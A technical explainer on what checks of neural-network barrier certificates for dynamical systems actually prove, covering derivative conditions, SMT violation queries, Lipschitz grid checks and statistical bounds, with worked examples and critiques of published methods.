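# What checks of learned barrier functions actually prove

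## What a barrier certificate proves, and what must be checked

A barrier function assigns a number to every state of a system, and the sign of that number separates safe states from unsafe ones. Control engineers use barrier functions to prove that a machine that starts in an acceptable condition will never reach a dangerous one, such as an aircraft hitting an obstacle. They can do this without simulating the system or solving its equations of motion, by showing that some inequalities, each about a single state, hold at every state in a given set.

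The mathematics goes back to 1942, when Mitio Nagumo published conditions under which the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a set. Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, translate the German original into English. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, recount that other mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970 and that it reappeared in the 2000s under the name "barrier certificate". The name comes from work such as Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, which searched for barriers among polynomials. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks*, used a neural network instead of a polynomial, to their knowledge for the first time. A network can approximate a barrier of almost any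 shape, but training doesn't guarantee that the result is a valid barrier, so someone has to check it afterwards.

### The three conditions

Suppose that the state x of a system is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and that it moves according to dx/dt = f(x). The path x(t) that it follows is a trajectory. The engineer fixes a set X of states to study and, within X, the initial states, where the system may start, and the unsafe states, which it must never reach. A barrier certificate is a function h that meets three conditions:

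1. h(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state.
2. h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. No trajectory that starts where h ≥ 0 ever gets to where h < 0.

Safety follows at once. A trajectory from an initial state starts where h ≥ 0 and stays there, and no unsafe state lies there. The guarantee has no time limit, which is more than any simulation can offer. (Prajna and Jadbabaie put the safe side at h ≤ 0, as do Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*. Flipping the sign of h turns their conditions into these.)

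Conditions 1 and 2 concern single states, but condition 3 concerns infinitely many trajectories over unlimited time, so nobody can check it directly. We instead replace it with a condition on how fast h changes along a trajectory. By the chain rule, this rate is dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x), the dot product of the gradient of h and the velocity, so it depends only on the current state.

If dh/dt > 0 at every state where h = 0, then no trajectory that starts in the set h ≥ 0 ever leaves it. Such a set is called invariant. To see why the condition is enough, suppose a trajectory did go from h ≥ 0 to h < 0. Since h changes continuously along the trajectory, there would be a last moment when h was zero, and just after it h would be negative. But dh/dt > 0 at that moment, so h would be positive just after it, which is a contradiction.

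Many papers weaken the inequality to dh/dt ≥ 0, but the argument above then fails, because h can have zero derivative at the boundary and decrease immediately afterwards. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) gives a short counterexample, h(x) = x³ with dx/dt = −1. The set h ≥ 0 is x ≥ 0, and its only boundary state is x = 0. Since dh/dt = −3x², the weak inequality holds there, yet every trajectory moves left at constant speed and leaves the set. The gradient of h vanishes at x = 0, so dh/dt is zero there whatever the dynamics are.

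Nagumo's theorem rules this case out. The version that Konda and colleagues state assumes that h is continuously differentiable, that its gradient is non-zero wherever h = 0, and that the system has exactly one trajectory from each state. Under these assumptions, the set h ≥ 0 is invariant if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. The set may not be invariant if a state has more than one trajectory. For example, dx/dt = −3x^(2/3) has infinitely many solutions from x = 0, because the state can stay at 0 forever or stay there until any time c ≥ 0 and then follow x = −(t − c)³. If h(x) = x, the gradient is 1 and dh/dt = 0 at the boundary, but every solution from x = 0 except the one that stays there leaves the set. Most papers exclude such systems by assuming that f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state the change in f per unit of distance is bounded.

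The gradient condition is easy to omit. Prajna and Jadbabaie's theorem requires dh/dt ≥ 0 on the boundary but places no separate condition on the gradient. The cubic example satisfies all their hypotheses with X = [−2, 2], initial states from 1 to 2 and unsafe states from −2 to −1, yet the trajectory from x = 1 reaches the unsafe state x = −1 after two time units. Ames and colleagues point out a similar omission in an earlier paper on control barrier functions, whose proof relied on Nagumo's theorem without stating the condition. The strict inequality avoids the problem because ∇h·f cannot be positive where ∇h is zero. Zhao and colleagues use the strict form, as does *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018).

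Prajna and Jadbabaie prove safety only for trajectories that remain in X, and Zhao and colleagues define safety the same way. If h is positive along part of the edge of X, a trajectory can leave X there and re-enter at an unsafe state without contradicting the theorem. This cannot happen if the whole set h ≥ 0 lies in the interior of X.

### A worked example

A system with one state variable is enough to show all of this. Let dx/dt = −x + x³ on X = [−0.9, 0.9]. The state 0 is at rest, and every other state in X drifts towards it. The initial states are those with |x| ≤ 0.3 and the unsafe states those with |x| ≥ 0.7. The candidate barrier is

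h(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

This is a neural network with two neurons, and it equals 0.5 − |x|.

At an initial state |x| is at most 0.3, so h is at least 0.2, and condition 1 holds. At an unsafe state |x| is at least 0.7, so h is at most −0.2, and condition 2 holds. The boundary h = 0 contains only the states 0.5 and −0.5. At x = 0.5 the velocity is −0.5 + 0.125 = −0.375 and the slope of h is −1, so dh/dt = 0.375. At x = −0.5 the velocity and the slope both change sign, so dh/dt is again 0.375. The strict inequality holds at both states, so the set h ≥ 0, which is the interval [−0.5, 0.5], is invariant. The interval lies well inside X, so no trajectory that starts in it can leave X. This proves that the system is safe.

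The network has a kink at x = 0, where its two linear pieces meet and it has no derivative. The argument still holds because it uses the derivative only where h = 0, and h(0) = 0.5. If the kink were on the boundary, where h = 0, the argument would require a derivative that does not exist.

Many papers check a different inequality, dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)), at every state in X, not only on the boundary. Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Dawson and colleagues mention α(h) = γh, with a positive constant γ, as the usual choice. The inequality lets h fall where it is positive, but only slowly as it nears zero, and requires h to rise where it is negative. Konda and colleagues show that a condition of this kind makes the gradient condition unnecessary if it holds on both sides of the boundary. If the inequality holds only where h ≥ 0, it doesn't by itself prove that trajectories stay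 there. The cubic example satisfies it at every such state, with α(h) = 3h^(2/3), and its trajectories still leave that region.

In the worked example, the inequality holds with α(h) = 0.4h everywhere except at the kink, where h has no derivative to test. It fails with α(h) = h. At x = 0.9 the barrier is −0.4, so the inequality requires dh/dt ≥ 0.4, but the actual value is 0.171. The barrier is the same function in both cases and is still a valid certificate, because the failure rules out only one sufficient condition.

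### Fixed controllers and available inputs

So far the motion has depended on the state alone. Most machines also have an input u, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, and move according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. A controller is a rule u = k(x) that sets the input from the state. Once an engineer fixes a controller, the motion again depends only on the state, and the three conditions apply unchanged to this closed-loop system.

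A control barrier function supports a different claim. Ames and colleagues define it as a function h for which, at every state in a region around the set h ≥ 0, some allowed input achieves dh/dt ≥ −α(h). If the gradient of h is also non-zero wherever h = 0, any Lipschitz controller that always picks such an input keeps the system where h ≥ 0. Engineers often use this inequality in a filter, which takes an input proposed by another controller and solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest input that satisfies the inequality.

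The words "some allowed input" make the condition depend on the input limits. Take dx/dt = x + u and the same h(x) = 0.5 − |x|. Without any input, the state 0.5 moves outward at speed 0.5. If the motor that supplies u can deliver any value between −1 and 1, then u = −1 turns the state back, and the condition holds at the boundary. If the motor can deliver only 0.4 in either direction, the state still moves outward at 0.1 or more, and h is not a control barrier function. A check that ignores the motor's limits would not distinguish these two cases.

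A valid control barrier function also does not prove that any particular controller is safe. If a second network controls the system and outputs u = 0 at x = 0.5, the system leaves the safe set, even though a safe input was available. Proving that the network is safe requires either substituting it into the system's equation and checking the closed-loop system, or showing that its output always satisfies the inequality.

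### Why a low training loss is not a proof

Training adjusts the weights of h to minimise a loss, a number that grows when the conditions fail. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, started each of their eight benchmarks with 500 or 1,000 sample states. Their basic loss has one term for sampled initial states, one for sampled unsafe states and one for the derivative at the boundary. The loss is an average over finitely many samples, while the conditions must hold for every state they cover.

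The mismatch is even worse for the derivative. The boundary h = 0 has no volume, so a random sample almost never lands on it. Peruffo and colleagues therefore trained on a belt of states where h is close to zero. They found that training could then reduce the loss simply by shaping h so that no samples fell in the belt. To prevent this, they rewarded samples in the belt at which the derivative had the right sign.

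A network can meet the conditions at every sample and break them in between. Suppose the samples in the worked example are the 181 multiples of 0.01 from −0.9 to 0.9. Now subtract from h the function

100·[ReLU(x − 0.201) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.205) + ReLU(x − 0.209)],

which takes three more neurons. This function is a narrow spike of height 0.4, and it is zero outside the interval from 0.201 to 0.209. At all 181 samples the new barrier has the same value and the same slope as the old one, so any loss computed from those samples is unchanged. At x = 0.205, however, it equals 0.295 − 0.4 = −0.105. That is an initial state, and condition 1 fails. Condition 3 fails too, because a trajectory that starts at 0.25 drifts left into the spike. The system itself is as safe as it ever was. What has gone is the proof.

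Training does produce false certificates in practice. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) used Zhao and colleagues' training method to train 24 ReLU networks on four systems with two to six state variables. Their checker refuted seven of the 24, including two for the system with only two variables, so even small systems can yield false certificates.

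### The violation query

To prove a statement about every state, it is enough to show that no state breaks it. Checkers therefore work with the negation of the three conditions, the violation query. With the signs converted, Peruffo and colleagues ask whether X contains a state x such that

- x is an initial state and h(x) < 0, or
- x is an unsafe state and h(x) ≥ 0, or
- h(x) = 0 and dh/dt < 0.

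They pass this formula to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers can be satisfied. If the answer is "unsat", no state in X violates the inequalities. In the worked example, no state satisfies any line of the formula. No state with |x| ≤ 0.3 makes 0.5 − |x| negative, no state with |x| ≥ 0.7 makes it non-negative, and the derivative is 0.375 at the two boundary states.

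An "unsat" result proves only the negation of the formula given to the solver. Because of this query's last line, "unsat" establishes only the weak inequality dh/dt ≥ 0, and the query contains no clause about the gradient. For h(x) = x³ and dx/dt = −1, with the initial and unsafe states chosen earlier, a perfect solver would correctly return "unsat" even though the system is unsafe. This gap may well be harmless for the networks that Peruffo and colleagues trained, but their query does not show this. Changing the last line to dh/dt ≤ 0 would close the gap, because "unsat" would then establish the strict inequality dh/dt > 0.

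A checker is sound if it never accepts a false certificate, and complete if it accepts every true one, given enough time. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that rejects everything is sound. A program that tests a thousand samples and accepts any candidate that passes is complete, because a true certificate passes every test, but the spike above shows that it is not sound. A safety guarantee depends on soundness. If a sound checker is incomplete, though, a candidate it rejects may still be a valid certificate.

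For polynomial systems, Ren and colleagues describe checking with the solver Z3 as sound and complete, so either answer is conclusive. For systems with sines or exponentials, they use the solver dReal. Its "unsat" answer is reliable, but its other answer allows for a small numerical error, so it does not by itself refute the certificate.

A counterexample is also useful as training data. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a learner trains a candidate on samples, a checker runs the violation query, and any state it returns is added to the samples for the next round. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that the technique comes from the automatic construction of computer programs, and *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents it as one instance of the general practice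 of training first and verifying afterwards. Peruffo and colleagues give the learner more than a single state by adding random points around each counterexample and moving them towards the worst violation. On six of their eight benchmarks the checker rejected the first candidate, and the hardest benchmark took eight rounds. Errors in training can't invalidate the result, because it depends only on the checker's final acceptance, but the loop is not guaranteed to stop.

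### What to ask of a published guarantee

Papers on learned barriers call quite different results "verified", so the first thing to find out is which formula was checked. It may be the strict inequality on the boundary, the weak inequality with or without the gradient condition, or the version with α. For a system with inputs, the formula may establish only that a good input exists.

The strength of the result also depends on which states were checked. A proof for every state in X is stronger than a test on a finite sample, but it still leaves open whether trajectories can leave X. Both kinds of check also rely on a model of the system. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods for neural control barriers assume full knowledge of the system, so their guarantees apply to a real machine only as far as f describes it.

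The checking method determines whether acceptance proves that the barrier conditions hold, and whether rejection proves that they fail. The same paper lists SMT solvers, reachable sets, polynomial approximations, Lipschitz bounds and ReLU verification among the methods in use, and says that SMT solvers scale poorly to deep networks.

The last thing to check is the arithmetic the computer used, because rounded numbers can satisfy an inequality that the exact ones violate. Peruffo and colleagues encountered this kind of problem when they tried SOSTOOLS, a numerical optimisation package that searches for polynomial barriers, on their eight benchmarks. It returned candidates for five. The solver Z3 confirmed one of these, found a counterexample to another, and reached no answer on the remaining three within the time limit.

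## Checks at sampled states: Lipschitz grids and statistical bounds

The simplest way to check a learned barrier is to evaluate its conditions at many states and look for failures. Researchers draw three different conclusions from such a test, and all three are called "verification". Some report only that they found few or no violations among the samples. Others use a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast a function can change per unit of distance, to conclude that the conditions also hold between the samples. Still others draw the samples at random and bound the probability of a violation.

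### What samples alone establish

In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) train a network that serves as both a barrier and a Lyapunov function (a function that decreases along trajectories and so proves that the system settles at a goal). Training penalises violations at random states. For a model car with five state variables, they used 125,000 samples. An even grid of the same size would have only about ten points along each axis. Three of the variables range from −3 to 3, so neighbouring points along those axes would be about 0.6 apart.

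They then evaluated the rate condition on a two-dimensional slice of the car's states, at points no more than 0.008 apart, and found violations of up to 0.0225 near the goal. They "do not claim to have exhaustively verified" their functions, and they say that good performance in simulation does not replace rigorous verification.

The paper defends the violations with the theory of almost Lyapunov functions, which shows that a system can still be stable if the decrease condition fails only in small regions. A trajectory may overshoot there, but it recovers, so shrinking the certified set slightly is enough. The main text treats this theory as applicable to the trained functions, while the appendix says only that the result "may generalize" to them. Even if it does, it applies only if the violating regions are small, which is a claim about every state. A plot of one slice through a five-dimensional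 set can't establish that, so the defence still depends on a check that covers every state, which the paper lacks.

### From a grid to every state

A Lipschitz constant closes the gaps between samples. Write the condition to be checked as c(x) ≥ 0. For condition 1, c is h itself, evaluated on the initial states. For condition 2 it is −h on the unsafe states, and for condition 3 it is dh/dt on the boundary. Now suppose that

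- c(p) ≥ m at every grid point p, for some positive margin m,
- c changes by at most L per unit of distance, and
- every state lies within a distance r of some grid point.

For any state x with nearest grid point p, c can fall by at most L·r between p and x, so c(x) ≥ m − L·r. The condition therefore holds at every state if L·r ≤ m, and holds strictly if L·r < m. Strict inequality is needed at the boundary unless someone also checks the gradient of h.

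Five samples are enough to prove the whole running example, where dx/dt = −x + x³ and the barrier h(x) = 0.5 − |x| has Lipschitz constant 1.

- At x = 0, h is 0.5. It is therefore at least 0.1 wherever |x| ≤ 0.4, which includes all the initial states.
- At x = 0.75 and x = −0.75, h is −0.25. It is therefore at most −0.1 wherever 0.6 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9, which includes all the unsafe states.
- The boundary must lie in what remains, 0.4 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.6. There dh/dt = |x| − |x|³, whose slope never exceeds 0.52 in size. At x = 0.5, dh/dt is 0.375 and no state in the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is more than 0.1 away, so dh/dt is at least 0.375 − 0.052 = 0.323 on all of it. A sample at −0.5 covers the mirror image.

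The bound of 0.323 is close to the true minimum, 0.336.

The same argument rejects the barrier with the narrow spike, which had passed at all 181 samples. The spike raises the Lipschitz constant of h to 101. The samples are 0.01 apart, so r = 0.005 and L·r = 0.505. Since h never exceeds 0.5, no sample has enough margin to guarantee that the condition holds throughout its neighbourhood.

The example also shows how to check a boundary that no sample is likely to land on. We need dh/dt to have enough margin at every sample where h might be zero nearby, meaning every sample where |h| is at most r times the Lipschitz constant of h.

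Condition 3 needs its own Lipschitz constant, because dh/dt = ∇h·f depends on both the gradient and the velocity. Suppose ∇h has length at most M₁ and Lipschitz constant L₁, and f has length at most M₂ and Lipschitz constant L₂. Then dh/dt has a Lipschitz constant of at most M₁L₂ + M₂L₁. For a ReLU network, ∇h jumps at the kinks, so L₁ does not exist on any region that contains a kink. The argument therefore works only inside a single linear region, as in the example, or for networks with smooth activation functions.

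### What a grid costs

How fine the grid must be depends only on the ratio m/L. Multiplying h by ten multiplies both the margin and the constant by ten, so the grid has to be just as fine. If the grid is uniform, a barrier with a small margin or a steep slope somewhere needs small gaps everywhere.

For a box of width 2 in every direction and r = 0.05, the grid needs 20ⁿ points for n state variables if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, because each point then covers a width of 0.1 along each axis. With straight-line distance, the corners of each small cube are further from its centre than the faces are, so the spacing must shrink from 2r to 2r/√n and the grid needs more points.

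| State variables | Points, largest-coordinate distance | Points, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 841 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2.56 million |
| 6 | 64 million | 13.8 billion |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 111 trillion |

The lower counts in the first column are at least partly offset by a larger L in most cases, because L must be defined with the same distance as r, and a function's Lipschitz constant is usually larger for largest-coordinate distance than for Euclidean distance, by a factor of up to √n.

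Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, cut the number of points by sampling densely only where the margin is small. They study systems that move in steps, where f(x) is the state after x and f includes the controller. Condition 3 then requires h(f(x)) ≥ 0 whenever h(x) ≥ 0. It involves no derivative, so Lipschitz constants for h and f are enough.

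With the signs converted, they test at each sample p whether h(f(p)) ≥ (1 − α)h(p) + δ, where α lies between 0 and 1 and δ is a small positive number. Suppose that p lies in a layer of the safe set where h is at least γ. Passing the test means that h(f(p)) is at least (1 − α)γ + δ. If x is within r of p, then f(x) is within L_f·r of f(p), and h differs between those two points by at most L_h·L_f·r. So the system stays in the set from x as long as

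r ≤ [(1 − α)γ + δ] / (L_h·L_f).

The permitted distance grows with γ. From a state deep inside the set, h can decrease a lot in one step without becoming negative, so samples there can be further apart.

In their example, a system with two state variables, a uniform grid needed 2,788,210 samples, and dividing the set into 32 layers reduced this to 273,676. With a looser requirement on how fast h may fall, the uniform grid needed 2,064,837 samples and the layered one 111,581. Layering therefore cut the number of samples by a factor of ten to twenty, which is very useful in two dimensions, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of state variables because every layer has to be filled with points.

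### Where the constant comes from

The proof needs L to be an upper bound on the rate of change, as Mulagaleti and Del Prete state in their theorem. For L_f, however, their algorithm suggests, as a simple approach, sampling many pairs of states, dividing the distance between the two successors by the distance between the two states, and taking the largest ratio. They acknowledge that this gives a lower bound: the ratio can never exceed the true constant and may fall well short of it. Their example uses an estimate of 1.4325. If the true constant is larger, the grid is too coarse and the certificate is unproved.

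This matters because samples that miss a violation also tend to miss the steep slope leading to it. Suppose that a condition on the interval [0, 1] has the value 0.1 everywhere except for one triangular dip, 0.3 deep and 0.002 wide. The condition fails at the bottom of the dip, where its value is −0.2. A grid with spacing 0.01 can miss the dip. Every sample then has the value 0.1, so every pair of samples gives a ratio of zero, and the estimate is L = 0. The check accepts because L·r = 0 ≤ 0.1.

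The true constant is 300, since the value falls by 0.3 over a distance of 0.001. With r = 0.005, L·r is 1.5, and the check rejects. With the correct constant and a margin of 0.1, the samples would have to be no more than 0.00067 apart. The condition fails on a stretch 0.0013 wide, so at least one sample would land in it and reveal the failure.

Random samples can also miss the violation. If we draw 1,000 uniformly, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − 0.00133)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. In roughly half of those cases no sample lands in the dip at all, so the estimated Lipschitz constant is again exactly zero.

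The network's weights are known, so its own Lipschitz constant can be bounded without estimation. One valid bound is found by multiplying the largest factors by which the layers can stretch a distance. In the running example, each of the two layers can stretch a distance by up to √2, so the bound is 2, while the true constant is 1. For the network with the spike, the bound is about 548 and the true constant is 101. Both bounds are loose, but neither is below the true constant, and the second reveals the spike without evaluating the network at any state. Tighter methods exist, including bound propagation, which a later section describes.

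The slope of the dynamics f is harder to bound. If we have a formula for f, we can derive a bound from it. If f is unknown, the Lipschitz constant has to be assumed or estimated from data. *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) fits polynomial barriers to data from unknown systems, but its algorithm requires the constant as an input. *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) estimates an upper bound on the constant from observations. This bound is asymptotic, meaning that it is guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited data. Its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)) for n data points and d dimensions, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100,000 times as much data in two dimensions and 100 billion times as much in eight.

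A check can also use a valid Lipschitz constant for the wrong function. In *Formal Synthesis of Barrier Certificates Using Fourier Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (AAAI 2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues build barriers from networks whose connections carry learned sums of sines and cosines. They state a grid theorem much like the one above and use the barrier's Lipschitz constant for all three conditions. They work through the proof for condition 1 and say that similar reasoning covers the other two. That is true of condition 2, apart from the difference between < and ≤, but not of condition 3, because the Lipschitz constant of h doesn't limit how fast dh/dt varies.

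The theorem has a counterexample with two state variables. Let h(x, y) = −x, with initial states where x ≤ −0.2 and unsafe states where x ≥ 0.2. Let y stay constant, and let every state move left at speed 1, except in a narrow strip between two rows of samples. Inside the strip, the velocity changes smoothly until the states in the middle move right at speed 1. The margin is at least 0.2 at every sample. The Lipschitz constant of h is L = 1, so if every state is within r = 0.1 of a sample, then L·r = 0.1 and h is a barrier according to the theorem. But a trajectory in the middle of the strip goes from the initial states to the unsafe ones.

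Their published certificates do not depend on this theorem, because the SMT solver dReal verified all of them. The algorithm uses the Lipschitz check only if dReal still finds counterexamples after ten rounds, and all seven benchmarks succeeded within four. The researchers also found dReal consistently faster than the Lipschitz method, and suggest that this is because of the size of the dataset. For one system with three state variables, they sampled 32,768 points. Even in a regular 32 × 32 × 32 grid, that many points would leave some states 0.1 away from the nearest sample, so the margin would have to be at least a tenth of L.

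### What the probability refers to

Random samples support a weaker statement that needs no Lipschitz constant. Suppose we fix h and then draw N states independently, and none of them violates a condition. If the violating states had a total probability of ε, all N samples would miss them with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. We choose a small number β and solve (1 − ε)ᴺ = β for ε. For N = 1,000 and β = 0.00001, this gives ε = 0.0114. We can then say with 99.999% confidence that a new random state violates the condition with probability at most 1.14%.

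That sentence contains two probabilities. The 1.14% refers to new states drawn from the same distribution as the samples, and the confidence refers to the draw of the samples themselves. In a longer paper, *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021), Salamati and colleagues explain the confidence this way: if someone ran the whole procedure many times with fresh data, at most a fraction β of the runs would give a wrong result. Because they study systems with random disturbances, their guarantee also bounds a third probability, that of the noise driving the system into an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Researchers call bounds of this general type PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the remaining risk ε.

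A certificate can be false even when ε is small. In the example with the dip, the violating stretch has probability 0.0013. If 1,000 samples all miss it, the statistical bound of 0.0114 is correct, but the condition still fails on that stretch.

Even a small share of bad states can produce a large share of bad trajectories. In the earlier example of the barrier with a spike, if initial states are drawn uniformly from −0.3 to 0.3, the barrier h is negative at only about 0.35% of them. But every trajectory that starts to the right of the spike drifts left through it, so nearly 16% of trajectories start where h ≥ 0 and then enter the region where h < 0. Because trajectories can all pass through the same narrow region, a bound on the probability of a bad state gives very little information about how many trajectories reach one.

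One remedy is to treat whole trajectories as the random samples. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this for groups of robots and drones that each react only to their neighbours. It trains a barrier and a controller together. The simple formula above no longer applies, because training fits the network to these same samples. The bound has to allow for how many different functions the training could have produced.

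For each agent, let ε be the probability that the barrier conditions fail somewhere along a new trajectory. The theorem assumes that the trained networks meet the conditions on all z training trajectories with a margin γ. With confidence 1 − δ, it then gives, for all N agents at once,

ε ≤ μ·(log³z / γ²)·R² + μ·log(N·log(4b/γ)/δ) / z.

Here b bounds the size of the quantity that the training tests, and R, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the available networks could fit pure noise. The theorem gives no value for the "universal constant" μ, so the formula can't be turned into a percentage. The formula does show that the risk shrinks with more data if R shrinks fast enough. Qin and colleagues also loosen the bound by training with a small margin, γ = 0.01, which makes 1/γ² equal to 10,000.

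"Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates" states that its bound covers only trajectories from the training distribution, which changes when a new controller leads the agents into new situations. The training therefore repeatedly collects data with the latest controller. The paper argues that the shift becomes negligible once this process settles, but leaves a systematic analysis to future work. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiments that train eight drones and then fly 1,024. With a method that corrects the controller during flight, the measured safety rates in those tests were 0.9956 in a maze and 0.9946 in a tunnel. Without it, they were 0.9741 and 0.9727. These rates are impressive for a group 128 times larger than the one in training, but because they are below 1, the learned set cannot be invariant in these environments.

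### Fewer samples for a weaker claim

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, obtain a numerical bound. They work in discrete time over a fixed horizon of T steps. They keep conditions 1 and 2 but let h fall along a trajectory, provided that each step lowers it by less than 1/T of the gap between its lowest value at an initial state and its highest value at an unsafe state. Over T steps, h therefore stays above its value at every unsafe state. The certificate proves safety for those T steps, 100 in their main benchmark, but not beyond them.

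Their bound rests on an idea called compression. If training on 20 of 1,000 trajectories would have produced exactly the same network as training on all of them, the other 980 had no influence on the result and can serve almost as fresh test data. The training algorithm keeps a list of the trajectories that influenced it, and a formula converts the length of the list into a risk ε, which is smaller for shorter lists. The formula doesn't include the number of state variables or a Lipschitz constant. For a system with eight state variables, 1,000 trajectories gave a risk of at most 0.019 with 99.999% confidence.

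The theorem covers both the change in h along trajectories and the sign of h on the initial and unsafe states. As implemented, though, the statistical bound relies on checking the signs only at a finite set of points. The paper describes these points as dense enough for an accurate approximation, but uses no Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps. The signs do not depend on the trajectory, so if h has the wrong sign at a single initial state, the certificate is invalid for every trajectory and the true risk is 1. Neural network checkers can prove the signs without any knowledge of the dynamics, since the signs depend only on the network and the two sets.

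They compare their method with an older one, which Ameneh Nejati, Abolfazl Lavaei and colleagues published in 2023 for deterministic systems with unknown dynamics. The older method draws random states, observes the next state for each, fits a barrier with the largest possible margin on the samples, and then uses a Lipschitz constant to extend the result to all states. Salamati and colleagues apply the same theory, the scenario approach, to systems with noise, and their formula shows what determines the number of samples needed.

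Suppose the fitted barrier has a margin of ε at every sample but violates a condition somewhere. With Lipschitz constant L, no sample can lie within ε/L of the violation. The ball of that radius around the violation takes up a share of the state space that shrinks like (ε/L)ⁿ for n state variables. The method needs enough random samples that, with confidence 1 − β, at least one would have landed in any such ball. This is the grid argument with random points in place of a grid, and the number of samples needed also grows exponentially with n. For ε/L = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the formula gives at least 460 samples for two variables, 46,000 for four and 460 million for eight, before allowing for the number of coefficients in the barrier.

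On a model of a DC motor with two state variables, Rickard and colleagues report that the older method needed 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes to produce a barrier with 99% confidence. Their own method needed 1,000 samples and less than a second. On a system with four state variables, the older method could guarantee a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰, which is practically zero, even with 10¹⁹ samples. The new method used 1,000 samples and bounded the risk at about 2%, with 99.999% confidence.

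These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a sample in the older method is one state and its successor, while a sample in the new method is an entire trajectory. More importantly, the older method shows with 99% confidence that every trajectory of the motor from the initial states is safe, while the new one shows, with the same confidence, that at most 1% of trajectories violate the certificate. Rickard and colleagues point out this difference and call the two approaches complementary.

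The four-dimensional comparison has another problem. One term in the equations of motion is √|x₁|, whose slope grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero. If the set of states includes points where x₁ = 0, the dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant there, and the older method doesn't apply to the system, even with 10¹⁹ or more samples. The paper estimates the constant from samples, which gives a finite value even when no finite constant exists.

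This matters more in their follow-up, *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025), because the new method needs Lipschitz constants there too. A computer can store a continuous trajectory only at separate moments, and h could fall too fast between them. Rickard and colleagues rule this out by requiring an extra margin in the recorded data. If the records are at most a time t apart and the system's speed is at most M₂, the state moves at most t·M₂ from the last record. In the notation used earlier, dh/dt then changes by at most t·M₂·(M₁L₂ + M₂L₁), which is the extra margin. This is the condition L·r ≤ m again, where r is the distance travelled between records.

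For a model of a jet engine, they report a risk of about 1.5% with 99% confidence from 1,000 trajectories, compared with 257,149 samples for the older method. But they estimated the Lipschitz constants from samples, so the reported risk depends on those estimates being high enough. They also test a continuous version of the four-dimensional system, again with a term in √|x₁|. This term is not Lipschitz near x₁ = 0, although their theorem assumes that f is Lipschitz.

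### The case for bounds without a model

There is good reason to accept the weaker guarantees of these methods. Stronger checks need the equations of motion, and Salamati and colleagues point out that a precise model is often unavailable or too complex to be useful. A statistical bound from recorded trajectories applies to the machine itself, as long as future runs start from the same distribution of states. The method of Rickard and colleagues also works when some initial states lead to danger. No valid barrier certificate exists in that case, but a bound on how often the system becomes unsafe is still meaningful.

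The same reasoning, however, makes the barrier hard to justify, because you can estimate how often trajectories become unsafe by running some and counting. Rickard and colleagues compared the two approaches on a two-dimensional benchmark. Training a safety certificate took about two hours and gave a risk bound of 0.044. Checking the same number of trajectories directly for safety took six seconds and gave a bound of 0.011, as the formula (1 − ε)ᴺ = β predicts. On a version of the benchmark in which some trajectories do become unsafe, the certificate gave a bound of 0.387 and direct counting gave 0.038, while the measured rate of unsafe trajectories was 0.013.

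They reply that a certificate has uses beyond the bound, above all as a step towards designing controllers. That may turn out to be right, and it is a reason to want a barrier function, but it doesn't make the safety guarantee any stronger. Unlike counting, a barrier can provide a proof that covers every trajectory. All the numerical comparisons above involved simulated systems with known equations, so a checker could have used those equations directly.

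## Checks by SMT solver: what "unsat" and "delta-sat" establish

An SMT solver requires neither samples nor a Lipschitz constant. If it returns "unsat" for a violation query, the conditions in the query hold everywhere in X. The formula contains the network's weights and the full equations of motion, and whether the solver finishes depends on which functions appear in it. For many systems, the solvers that finish are those that solve a slightly different problem.

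### Why exact solvers stall

If the barrier, the dynamics and the sets are all polynomial, an algorithm can always settle the query. Alfred Tarski proved this for every statement about real numbers that uses only polynomials. However, *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) notes that the general method is doubly exponential even for linear formulas, so its running time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. A violation query is an easier special case because it only concerns whether a violating state exists, but the time needed to settle it can still rise steeply.

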